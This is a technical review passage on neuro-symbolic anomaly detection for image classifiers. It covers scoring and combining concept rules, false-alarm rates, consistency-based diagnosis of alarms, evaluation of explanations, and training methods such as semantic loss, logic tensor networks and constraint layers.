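Kirchheim and Ortmeier first convert a conventional detector's score into a survival value s, the share of normal images expected to score at least as high. An ordinary image might have s = 0.5, while an extreme outlier has s near 0. They then multiply the rule score R by s, and higher values of the combined score R × s are again more suspicious.

Suppose the weights add up to 10 and one rule has a weight of 5:

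| Image | R | s | R × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the rules, looks ordinary | −10 | 0.50 | −5.00 |
| Breaks the rule, looks ordinary | −5 | 0.50 | −2.50 |
| Satisfies the rules, looks unusual | −10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Breaks the rule, looks unusual | −5 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The order is sensible only because R is negative. Multiplying a negative number by a small s moves it up toward 0, which makes the outlier more suspicious. If the weights of the satisfied rules add up to a negative number, R is positive and the conventional score rates outliers as less suspicious than ordinary images. With R = 2, an ordinary-looking image gets 1.00 and an extreme outlier gets 0.02. This could happen because the weights start at −1 and some may stay negative, as the makeup rule's weight for CelebA probably did.

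Multiplication also makes the combined score depend on rules that every image satisfies. Adding such a rule with a weight of 90 would change the two values of R from −10 and −5 to −100 and −95. The rules alone would still rank all images in the same order, but breaking the rule would now shift the combined score by 5% instead of 50%. With 43 weights of 4.89 each, a violation would shift it by only about 2%. Some reported gains are larger than a shift this small would normally allow, so the actual weights or survival values presumably differ from those assumed here.

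One alternative is to multiply s by −exp(Σ wᵢφᵢ). This number is always negative, and breaking the stop-sign rule divides it by 133 whatever other rules the system has. Leaving out Z then doesn't change the combined ranking, because Z divides every score by the same number. Kirchheim and Ortmeier make the same claim about their version, but that version also drops the exponential, and the claim is then true only of the rule score by itself. They do not test the alternative.

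### Results with weighted rules

The table shows AUROC × 100, averaged over ten training runs. Each concept detector here is a separate network, because a shared encoder removed the advantage of adding rules.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 86.17 | 51.06 |
| Weighted rules | 86.16 | 84.13 |
| Ensemble | 99.80 | 83.43 |
| Strict rules + ensemble | 99.85 | 54.46 |
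| Weighted rules + ensemble | 99.89 | 90.42 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23 | 95.12 |
| Weighted rules + Mahalanobis | 99.71 | 96.01 |

On traffic signs, weighting the rules makes almost no difference when they are used alone. An image can break at most one rule, and all images that break none tie, so the weights only change the ranking of images that break one. Adding the weighted rules to the ensemble raised the AUROC from 99.80 to 99.89 and lowered FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.54%. Strict rules lowered FPR95 slightly more, to 0.48%.

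On CelebA, the rules need weights to be useful. Strictly enforcing the five rules found by the search lowers the ensemble from 83 to 54, while weighted rules reach 84 on their own and improve the ensemble by 7 points.

The best result on faces without outlier training, 96.0, is less impressive, because the Mahalanobis detector reaches 95.1 without rules and the standard errors of the two figures are 0.9 and 1.2. The comparison also favors the rules, which were selected by a search that used outlier images, while the Mahalanobis detector used none. The test outliers came from other sources, but using examples of non-faces to select the rules is still an advantage.

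Kirchheim and Ortmeier combined the weighted rules with each of eight conventional detectors, and all eight detectors improved on both datasets. But on faces, five of the eight combinations did worse than the rules alone. For example, the highest-probability detector rose from 48.7 to 60.7, well below the 84.1 that the rules scored alone. Multiplying by the score of a detector that does no better than guessing mostly adds noise, so engineers should compare a combination with both of its parts.

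The combination is also sensitive to how the survival values are computed. The published version fits a generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves designed to model maximum values, to the normal scores. With any of the four other curves tested, the combined AUROC on traffic signs fell to between 98.60 and 99.76, below the 99.80 of the ensemble without rules. A poor choice of curve can therefore more than cancel the gain from adding rules. Ranking a new score among stored normal scores would avoid choosing a curve, but it could not distinguish between images that score higher than all the stored ones.

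On traffic signs, a handful of rules barely beat guessing, and performance rose steadily as the researchers added the rest. This is expected, because a foreign image can fail a rule only if the system has one for the sign type the classifier assigns to it. If the classifier spread foreign images evenly over the 43 types, each rule would add about 0.8 points of AUROC. The stop-sign rule added much more than most, perhaps because the classifier mistakes many foreign images for stop signs.

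Running cost is a minor concern, since the rule check takes only milliseconds per batch and leaving out Z makes it faster still.

### Why a high AUROC can still mean mostly false alarms

AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If a fraction π of all images is anomalous, and the monitor flags a share t of the anomalous images and a share f of the normal ones, then

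share of correct alarms = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This example uses the two best combinations without outlier training from the previous table. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not define FPR95, so we assume it is the share of normal images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the foreign ones.

| Foreign images | Traffic signs: AUROC 99.89, FPR95 0.54% | Faces: AUROC 96.01, FPR95 14.17% |
|---|---|---|
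| 1 in 10 | 95% correct | 43% correct |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 0.07% |

If a million images included 100 foreign ones, the traffic-sign detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 5,400 false alarms. Under the other convention for FPR95, the threshold flags 5% of normal images, so 0.2% of the alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct at this rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector could flag only about one normal image in 10,500. The traffic-sign test set has 12,630 normal images, so such a detector would flag about one of them, too few to measure its false-alarm rate reliably. A monitor for rare violations needs a much larger set of normal images than these benchmarks provide, and engineers should choose its threshold by the number of false alarms they can handle.

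### Rules compared with a one-class detector on aircraft data

A rule checker should also beat a statistical detector that has access to the same concepts, but none of the image experiments above includes this comparison. *NeSySpec* includes it for aircraft specifications. It checks the declared wingspan, mass, range and other figures for 107 aircraft types against 12 physical relations. For instance, a wing's aspect ratio must equal its span squared divided by its area.

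The anomalies were real records with artificial changes. The researchers kept a changed record only if a reference program, which checks the same relations, flagged it. The table gives the AUROC for finding these records. The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal records without labeled errors.

| Detector | Test aircraft | Six unseen families | Business jets, an unseen class |
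|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with fixed limits | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.924 |
| One-class detector | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.901 |
| Graded rules with learned limits | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.934 |
| Neural network trained on labeled errors | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the raw figures | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.616 |

The one-class detector beat the fixed rules on the test aircraft and the unseen families, even though the selection of test errors favored rules. But it still relied on expert knowledge, because its inputs were the physical quantities used in the rules, such as the gap between the declared and the calculated aspect ratio. The Mahalanobis distance, which used only the raw figures, did much worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which quantities to compute, and less from the rules applied to them.

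On business jets, the fixed rules scored higher than the one-class detector, which suggests that rules may generalize better to new kinds of aircraft. This result is fragile because measuring violations of the limits as log ratios lowered the fixed rules' score from 0.924 to 0.720, and the validation data contained no business jets to guide the choice between the two measures.

The equivalent test for images would train a one-class detector on the concept probabilities of normal photographs. It could learn from ordinary road signs that "stop sign" goes with "red" and "octagon", and might then flag a blue stop sign without a written rule. If the detector matched the rule checker's AUROC, the remaining advantages of rules would be their explanations, the ease of editing them, and their use for concepts with little normal data.

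*NeSySpec* also compares ways to merge the graded scores. The standard version takes the mean over the relations that can be checked. A generalized mean that gives large violations more influence did about as well, at 0.983, 0.980 and 0.940 on the three groups. A learned combination with non-negative weights reached 0.976 and 0.993 on the first two groups but only 0.822 on business jets, where the plain mean reached 0.934. Weights fitted to familiar aircraft evidently did not suit a new class. The same could happen to a vision monitor moved to a country with different road signs.

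Ties were another problem for the fixed rules, because every record that broke no rule scored exactly 0. At the threshold for catching 90% of the errors, the fixed rules flagged 33% of a set of valid but slightly noisy records when ties were split proportionally, and 100% when every tie counted as an alarm. The graded rules flagged 9%.

The results were much lower in a second test, which labeled every altered record as wrong, whether or not the change broke a relation. The graded rules scored between 0.70 and 0.75. About a third of the altered records, 613 of 1,810, broke none of the relations, so a rule checker could have found them only by luck.

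A monitor can also use a statistical detector to raise the alarm and the rules to identify the likely fault. In the aircraft study, the neural network and the rules together flagged 90% of the faulty test records and correctly named a broken relation in them. The graded rules alone reached 93%, but their false-alarm rate on valid, noisy records was about 9 percentage points higher.

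## Tracing an alarm to a rule and a concept

An engineer who receives an alarm about the blue stop sign needs to know what triggered it. The program can list the rules the image broke, find the part of a rule that failed, or work out which concept values would have to change for the rule to hold.

### Ranking the rules

Ascárate and colleagues explain an alarm by listing the k rules with the highest violation scores. For the blue stop sign, the stop-sign rule comes first with a score of 0.86. With a single classifier for all 43 sign types, no other rule can score above 0.05.

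The top rule explains the whole alarm only if the program merges the scores by taking the maximum. If it takes the mean, a blurry image that scores 0.30 on each of five rules may raise an alarm, and the top rule accounts for only a fifth of it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, a system for factory inspection, instead look for a small set of rule scores that is enough to raise the alarm. Their total score is the highest rule score z plus 1% of the sum of all of them:

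s = max z + 0.01 Σ z

Suppose the alarm threshold is 3. A rule that scores 4 gives a total of 4.04, so that rule alone is a sufficient explanation. If two rules score 2.96 and 2.90, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they give 3.02, so the explanation has to include both. The system also links each score to a measurement. In one image, a rope's length relative to a reference was 1.362, above the normal upper limit of 1.174.

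With weighted rules, the rule score can be split exactly into the contribution of each broken rule. In Kirchheim and Ortmeier's Markov logic network, breaking the stop-sign rule adds its weight, about 4.89, to the score. Their example is an image labeled "stop sign" with the wrong shape. A blue octagon with the same label would raise the score by the same amount, because the rule either holds or fails as a whole. Since weights can be negative, a list of broken rules should show whether each rule's weight is positive or negative.

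The split is no longer exact when the program multiplies the rule score by a conventional detector's survival value. Suppose the weights add up to 10, the broken rule has a weight of 5, and the survival value is 0.5 for an ordinary image but 0.01 for this one. The combined score rises from −5.00 to −0.05, a difference of 4.95. The broken rule contributes 2.50 of that difference if we change the rule score first and the survival value second, but 0.05 if we change them in the opposite order.

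### Descending the graph

For the blue stop sign, the root of the rule graph has a value of 0.14 and "red and octagon" has 0.09. The antecedent is probably true, so the program moves down from the root to "red and octagon". That node is true only if both its inputs are true, and "red" is the low one, at 0.10, so the explanation is that the sign is not red.

Ascárate and colleagues offer the most-violated subformula as an optional part of the explanation. The lowest value in the graph does not reliably identify this subformula. When an image violates the rule "a stop sign is not blue", the concept responsible has a high value. A photograph of a bicycle may satisfy a rule containing "red and octagon" even though the value of that subformula is close to 0.

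The program therefore has to track which value each node should have had. The root should be true, which requires a false antecedent or a true consequent, and a negated edge reverses the required value. For the blue stop sign, this gives:

| Concept | Value that would help satisfy the rule | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop sign | false | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| red | true | 0.10 | 0.90 |
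| octagon | true | 0.90 | 0.10 |

"Stop sign" is as much a suspect as "red". Going straight to the consequent assumes that the classifier's label is correct.

With learned operators, the trace stops one step earlier, because the operator for "red and octagon" never computes a separate value for "red". The program can still look up the color detector's 0.10, but the operator did not use that number.

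### The smallest change that restores consistency

With a cutoff of 0.5, the three concepts are true, false and true. The next table shows the violation score after reversing one concept at a time by setting it to exactly 0 or 1.

| Change | Rule | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| none | broken | 0.86 |
| "red" becomes true | satisfied | 0.10 |
| "stop sign" becomes false | satisfied | 0 |
| "octagon" becomes false | broken | 0.95 |

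Changing either "red" or "stop sign" alone would restore consistency. If we assume that the rule holds for this image and that the concepts are otherwise independent, the probabilities give a 63% chance that only "red" is wrong and a 30% chance that only "stop sign" is wrong. The other permitted combinations account for the remaining 7%.

This is an instance of consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized in 1987. His theory covers any device with a description of how its components should behave, such as an electronic circuit, and an observation that contradicts the description. It uses two definitions:

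- A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working correctly, given the observation.
- A minimal diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the observation consistent with the description, provided that no smaller part of the set would do so.

Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one component from every conflict.

In a rule checker, the components are the detectors. With the stop-sign rule alone, the only minimal conflict for the blue stop sign is between the type and color detectors, so either one could be at fault. Using all 43 traffic-sign rules narrows this down. No sign in the dataset is a blue octagon, so changing only the type no longer resolves the conflict. The table compares this sign with the partly hidden sign that the classifier mislabeled "Keep Right".

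| Detected | Minimal conflicts | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| stop sign, blue, octagon | {type, color}, {color, shape} | {color}, {type, shape} |
| Keep Right, yellow, square | {type, color}, {type, shape} | {type}, {color, shape} |

One minimal diagnosis can contain more components than another minimal diagnosis. The blue octagon could be a misread Keep Right sign, which is a blue circle, but then both the type and the shape would be wrong. For the hidden sign, the smallest diagnosis is correct. The color and shape detectors were right, and changing the type to "Priority Road" makes it agree with both.

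If somebody has painted a stop sign blue, the smallest diagnosis wrongly identifies the color detector as faulty, even though it correctly reported blue. To avoid this, the program can treat the rule as another component that may fail for a particular image. With the stop-sign rule alone, a single fault could then lie in the type, the color or the rule, and logic cannot determine which.

### What a broken rule leaves open

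The same broken rule and the same score can have four different causes:

| Cause | Example | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| The image is odd | Somebody painted a stop sign blue | The sign |
| The class is wrong | The classifier labels a yellow square "Keep Right" | The label |
| A detector misreads a concept | Blue light falls on a red stop sign | The color detector |
| The rule is false | An unripe banana is green, not yellow | The rule |

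When an alarm has several possible causes, additional broken rules can help distinguish them. Kirchheim and colleagues show a foreign image that their classifier labeled "Priority Road" with 100% confidence. The color and shape detectors found a red square, while a Priority Road sign is a yellow square. That conflict alone might suggest a misread color, but the traffic sign detector also found no sign. This broke a separate rule and suggested that the image itself was foreign.

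In the primate experiment, alarms often coincided with a wrong class. The classifier had mislabeled 46.8% of the rejected normal photographs, compared with 18.6% of all normal ones. The check therefore rejected mislabeled normal photographs at nearly four times the rate of correctly labeled ones.

Every rejected primate is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to find foreign images, and Kirchheim and colleagues note that these rejections lower their scores. But almost half of the rejections are correct if the monitor is meant to stop a system from acting on wrong labels, which is arguably the better standard for a safety monitor.

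Even by that standard, the check missed most of the errors. It rejected between 5% and 11% of normal photographs, as calculated earlier, so it caught only about 13% to 28% of the mislabeled ones. The classifier had mislabeled 15% to 17% of the photographs the check accepted. Many mistakes break no rule. For example, if the classifier confuses a gibbon with another lesser ape, its label still agrees with "lesser ape" and "ape".

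The other 53.2% of the rejected photographs had the right label, so at least one of the seven yes/no detectors must have been wrong on each one. Kirchheim and colleagues do not report how many mislabeled photographs a simple threshold on the classifier's confidence would have caught, so we can't tell whether the rules add anything to error detection.

### Attributions and causes

An attribution identifies the parts of a calculation that produced a score, while a causal explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. Ascárate and colleagues say they offer only attributions, which identify the rules that an image probably breaks.

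Setting "red" to 1 in the formula lowers the blue sign's score from 0.86 to 0.10, but this shows only how the formula behaves. Painting the real sign red would change the image, which might also raise the probability of "stop sign". With learned operators, changing "red" from 0.10 to 1 would leave the satisfaction probability unchanged, even though repainting the sign might change it. Testing whether the color caused the alarm would require repainting the sign or editing the photograph, then running the whole system again.

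### Explaining detectors that have no rules

Conventional OOD detectors do not use named concepts, so anyone explaining their output has to find concepts afterward. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first method for doing this. They applied it to five detectors attached to a classifier for 50 kinds of animal.

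The method learns a set of directions in the feature space of one of the classifier's inner layers. An image's score for a concept measures how strongly its features point in that direction. A small network then reconstructs the features from these scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the OOD detector run on the reconstruction. If the detector still works, the concepts contain most of the information it needs. Choi and colleagues call their measure of this detection completeness:

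completeness = (AUROC with reconstructed features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, completeness is 0.75.

Concepts that explain a classifier may not explain its OOD detector. When Choi and colleagues trained concepts only to preserve the classifier's predictions, the classifier kept almost 98% of its above-chance accuracy. The corresponding measure for a detector based on the highest class probability, called completeness, was only 0.774. Completeness rose to 0.960 when they also trained the concepts to match the detector's scores and to separate the images the detector accepted from those it rejected.

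The method ranks concepts by their Shapley value, the average gain in completeness from adding a concept to subsets of the others. For images classified as collies, the top two concepts looked like "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector wrongly accepted one foreign photograph that scored as high on the fur concept as ordinary collie photographs do. The mistake was understandable because the photograph did contain such fur.

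Somebody has to name these concepts by looking at example images. The concepts also aren't tied to any rules, so the method can show that an image has unusually little "dolphin-like skin" but not that it breaks a rule. The explanation is also an approximation. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still disagree about individual images, so Choi and colleagues added a penalty for differences on each image.

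### Checking text facts with a theorem prover

*LogicAD* (Jin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) first turns the image into text. A vision-language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) describes the image and selected regions of it three times, and a filter removes descriptions that differ too much from the others. A language model converts the text into logical facts, such as "one apple on the left". The theorem prover Prover9 then checks whether these facts contradict a description of a normal product. If they do, *LogicAD* classifies the image as abnormal.

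In their example, the left side of a breakfast box should hold an apple or a nectarine, but not both. The system explains a violation with a minimal set of facts that contradicts the normal description, here "one apple on the left" and "one nectarine on the left". Either fact alone would be fine. If each fact counts as a component, this set is a minimal conflict in Reiter's terms. For the painted sign, the equivalent set would be "stop sign" and "blue", and it would not show which of the two is wrong.

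The prover also needs background assumptions, for instance that an apple is not a tangerine. Another is that any expected item the text doesn't mention has a count of zero. This lets the system detect missing items, but it also causes a false alarm when the description omits tangerines that are present.

On the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, the prover version reached an F1 of 83.3 with one normal reference image per category. A version that compared text embeddings instead reached 83.7 at its best threshold, with an AUROC of 86.0. The prover version therefore provided explanations with almost no loss of accuracy, though processing took a few seconds per image.

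Later work suggests that the main weakness of such systems is perception rather than reasoning. In *CASCADE*, Kim, Im and Cho (2026) had a vision-language model check one requirement at a time. Asking it to reason step by step or revise its answer improved accuracy by at most one point. Marking each object in the image raised balanced accuracy on a counting requirement from 56.7 to 97.4, where 50 is guessing. On measurements, the same marks gave only 60.3, while a coordinate grid gave 69.1. When such a system reports a broken rule, the cause may therefore well be a misread concept.

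For most checks, Ji and colleagues apply rules to detected objects and their measurements, without using text descriptions. They report an AUROC of 98.19 on the same five categories, but their system needs normal images with labeled components. *Interpretable Logical Anomaly Classification via Constraint Decomposition and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task as naming the broken rule and trains a model to answer a series of smaller questions about each requirement.

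*LADBench* (2026) tests a different problem, finding a fault without being given a rule, on more than 1,000 synthetic images. A model gets full credit for finding the fault without help, 66% if it first has to be told that a fault exists, and 33% if it also needs a hint about the category. The best model in the June 2026 test scored 70.11%.

### Testing whether explanations are correct and useful

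Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, check written explanations claim by claim. A small language model extracts what an explanation claims about the verdict, the type of defect and its location on a 3 × 3 grid. A fixed formula then compares these claims with the dataset's annotations. Faithfulness measures whether the claims are correct, and completeness measures how much of the annotated information they cover. For a product with a scratch at the upper left, the formula gives:

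| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| There is a defect | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| There is a dent at the upper left | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| There is a scratch at the upper left | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| There is no defect | 0 | 0 |

The researchers collected more than 1,600 expert ratings of 640 explanations from 11 models. On the main test set, the rank correlation between the automatic scores and one expert's ratings was 0.940 for faithfulness and 0.890 for completeness.

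They then scored 11,586 explanations. Average completeness ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across models on a dataset of visible defects, but only from 0.36 to 0.49 on MVTec LOCO, which includes logical anomalies. A model that always gave the correct verdict and nothing else would score at least 0.50, so wrong verdicts must account for part of the shortfall. On average, explanations from models built for anomaly detection differed only slightly in quality from those of general models, and the differences were not statistically significant.

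"Faithfulness" here means that an explanation is true of the image. Elsewhere, it often means that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation could meet only the first definition if a model flagged an image because of its background but correctly described a scratch. Rule attributions meet the second definition because they come directly from the calculation, but they can be false about the image if a detector misreads a color.

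Ascárate and colleagues do not test their attributions. Their labels show which rules each image really breaks, so they could easily count how often the top-ranked rule is among them. The aircraft study *NeSySpec* ran such a test for its own rules.

Neither Ascárate and colleagues nor Kirchheim's group measured whether rule attributions help people. The experts in the *AnomalyJev* study rated explanations but did not use them to make decisions. A direct test would show inspectors the same alarms with and without naming the broken rule, and record how often they identify the real cause. It should include cases like the painted stop sign, where the smallest diagnosis lists a correct detector as faulty, because a plausible explanation could also mislead people.

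## Using the same rules during training: semantic loss, logic tensor networks and related methods

A rule checker judges an image after its networks have finished training. Engineers can also use the stop-sign rule earlier, by penalizing a network during training when its outputs are likely to break the rule. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, write the general form as

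total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the rule penalties)

where λ sets how much the rules count. The penalty can be almost the same number as a monitor's violation score, but training aims to remove violations from the outputs, while a monitor needs to see them.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the best-known penalty of this kind. It is minus the logarithm of the satisfaction probability, computed by weighted model counting:

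semantic loss = −log Σ (probability of each combination of concepts that satisfies the rule)

For the blue stop sign, the combinations that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 0.1355, so the loss is 2.00. The table adds an ordinary stop sign and a bicycle.

| Image | Satisfaction probability | Violation score | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue stop sign | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
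| Bicycle | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If v is the violation score, the semantic loss is −log(1 − v), which rises whenever v rises. For a single rule and the same concept probabilities, both numbers therefore rank images in the same order and have the same AUROC, so a monitor would gain nothing by switching from one to the other.

The logarithm does matter in training, because it gives the strongest correction to outputs that clearly break a rule. A small change in v changes the loss by 1/(1 − v) times that amount, which is a factor of 7.4 for the blue sign and 1.2 for the ordinary one.

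That correction can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the program could adjust the blue sign's three logits directly and took one gradient step of size 1. "Stop sign" would fall from 0.95 to 0.93, "red" would rise from 0.10 to 0.16, and "octagon" would rise from 0.90 to 0.91. The violation score would fall from 0.86 to 0.79. But if somebody has painted the sign blue, the color detector was right and the step has made its output less accurate. The penalty depends only on whether the outputs are consistent with each other, so it doesn't show which one is wrong.

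Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, semantic loss is the only function that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom requires that a stricter rule never has a lower loss. Equivalent formulas therefore always have the same loss, which is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic. The researchers tried two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one class is true". One always equaled 1, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

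The penalty needs no labels, so training can also use unlabeled images. The next table shows accuracy in percent when the only rule is that each image belongs to exactly one class.

| Images | Labeled examples | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 |
| Handwritten digits | all | 99.34 | 99.36 |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 |
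| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 |

The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run. On digits with 100 labels, a simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions reached 96.27% accuracy, so most of the gain came from making the network more confident. With all the labels, semantic loss made almost no difference, because a network that fits its training labels already satisfies the rule.

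More complex rules are harder to enforce this way. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest path through a grid of 16 points. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct paths from 6% to 29%. When the task was to predict how people rank four types of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. Dickens and colleagues explain that such penalties cannot guarantee consistency, because no logical reasoning takes place when the trained network makes a prediction.

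### Logic tensor networks

The rule graphs in the earlier sections use a fixed list of concepts for the whole image, so they cannot express "every stop sign is attached to a pole" when the number of signs and poles is not fixed in advance. An engineer could write this rule out for up to ten signs and ten poles, but would need 100 separate concepts of the form "sign 3 is attached to pole 7".

Logic tensor networks use first-order logic, which adds variables for objects, relations between objects, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". They represent each object, such as a box around part of an image, as a list of numbers. Each predicate is a network that outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The network for "is a stop sign" takes one object as input, and the network for "is attached to" takes two.

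For the operators, Badreddine and colleagues use the product version of fuzzy logic. Their quantifiers are generalized means of the truth values t₁ to tₙ for the n objects:

there is: ((1/n) Σ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

for every: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − tᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, both are plain averages. As p grows, the first approaches the highest truth value and the second approaches the lowest.

Suppose a photograph has two signs and two poles, and only the first sign is attached to a pole. The middle columns of the table give the truth value of "this is a pole and the sign is attached to it", and p is 2.

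| Sign | "Is a stop sign" | With pole 1 | With pole 2 | "There is a pole it is attached to" | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The rule for every sign then has the value

1 − √((0.38² + 0.73²)/2) ≈ 0.42

Training adjusts the networks to raise the combined truth value of all the formulas. Labels such as "box 7 is a stop sign" are also formulas, so learning from labels and from rules has the same objective. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* still uses both quantifier formulas in its 2026 version of the method, for data such as loan applications.

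The means can give a true statement a low value and a false one a high value. If a sign is certainly attached to one of ten poles and certainly not to the others, "there is a pole it is attached to" should be true, but with p = 2 its value is only √(1/10), or about 0.32. A "for every" rule with one clear exception among 1,000 objects should be false, but its value is still about 0.97.

This tolerance is deliberate. Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, point out that the original version took the minimum, so a single tailless cat made "every cat has a tail" false. They replaced the minimum with a mean because they wanted such rules to hold "normally". But a monitor has to find the exception, so it should use the value for each object, such as the 0.27 for the second sign, rather than the value for the whole rule.

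Donadello and colleagues tested the method on 10,103 photographs with labeled objects and parts. The rules specified which parts each kind of object can have and, for example, that a part of an object cannot contain that object. For indoor objects, the logic tensor network's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.800, compared with 0.756 for the object detector that supplied its inputs. The detector alone did better on animals, by 0.05, and on vehicles, by 0.037. The more direct test of the rules compared a logic tensor network trained with them to one trained on labels alone. The network trained with rules did better on indoor objects, and its advantage grew when the researchers corrupted 10% to 40% of the training labels.

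### Why implications mostly lower the antecedent

A network can satisfy "a stop sign is red and octagonal" by giving "red" and "octagon" higher probabilities or by giving "stop sign" a lower one. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) calculates which change training favors. In the product version, the rule's truth value is 1 − a + ab, where a is the truth value of the antecedent ("stop sign") and b is that of the consequent ("red and octagonal"). Lowering a by a small amount raises the rule's truth value by 1 − b times that amount, while raising b by the same amount raises it by a times that amount.

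| Image | a | b | Effect of lowering the antecedent | Effect of raising the consequent | Consequent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Blue stop sign | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 83% |

Most things are neither stop signs nor red octagons, so most images are like the bicycle example, and most of the training signal lowers antecedents. Semantic loss splits the signal between antecedent and consequent in the same proportions, because its logarithm multiplies both effects by the same number.

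In an experiment on handwritten digits, van Krieken and colleagues labeled only 1% of the images and added rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit". The network reached 95.0% accuracy without rules. The last two columns show how much of each kind of change was correct according to the hidden labels.

| Implication | Accuracy | Consequent's share | Correct when lowering antecedents | Correct when raising consequents |
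|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Product | 96.9% | 8% | 99% | 85% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 97% | 88% |
| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 97% | 1% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | – | 7% |

So lowering the antecedent is usually right, and it may be the main reason the rules helped. The Gödel version never lowers it and performed worst of the five. In another run, van Krieken and colleagues kept only the rules about pairs of equal digits, in which the digits appear only in the antecedent. Antecedents received 95% of the signal, and digit recognition still improved slightly, to 95.6%.

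Rare cases cause trouble. Suppose a half-hidden stop sign scores 0.5 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "red and octagon". Lowering the antecedent's score then has an effect of 0.8, while raising the consequent's score has an effect of 0.5, so training mainly teaches the network that this is not a stop sign. Repeated over many images, this could make unusual stop signs harder to recognize. A monitor could then miss violations involving those signs, because it can catch a violation only if it recognizes the antecedent.

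One remedy is to pass the truth value through an S-shaped curve. Van Krieken and colleagues explain in the longer version of their analysis that this leaves only a small signal for images in which both parts are clearly false. Accuracy on the digits rose to 97.3%.

### Layers that cannot break a rule

A penalty makes violations rarer, but some systems rule them out completely. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that computes

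p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here y is a combination of concepts, q(y) is its probability without the rules, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q(y) × c(y) over all combinations, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the blue stop sign, with q computed by treating the concepts as independent.

| Stop sign | Red | Octagon | Before: q | After: p |
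|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.0855 | 0.63 |
| false | false | true | 0.0405 | 0.30 |
| false | true | true | 0.0045 | 0.03 |
| false | false | false | 0.0045 | 0.03 |
| false | true | false | 0.0005 | under 0.01 |
| the three combinations that break the rule | | | 0.8645 | 0 |

The most probable answer is now an ordinary red stop sign. A rule checker that uses only these outputs computes a violation score of 0 for this and every other image, so it raises no alarm.

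Ahmed and colleagues compute both q and c with compiled circuits, so q can represent dependencies between the concepts and the running time stays linear in the size of the combined circuit. They report better accuracy than competing methods on label hierarchies, paths and rankings, with no violations. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends such guarantees to algebraic constraints, such as inequalities between numbers.

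### What a monitor can still recover

The violation can still be measured from the blue sign's calculation. Z, the satisfaction probability, is 0.1355, so a program could compute 1 − Z = 0.86 before dividing and use it as the violation score. It could also compare each concept's score before and after the layer to find where the layer overrode the detectors. "Red" rises from 0.10 to 0.67, and "stop sign" falls from 0.95 to 0.63.

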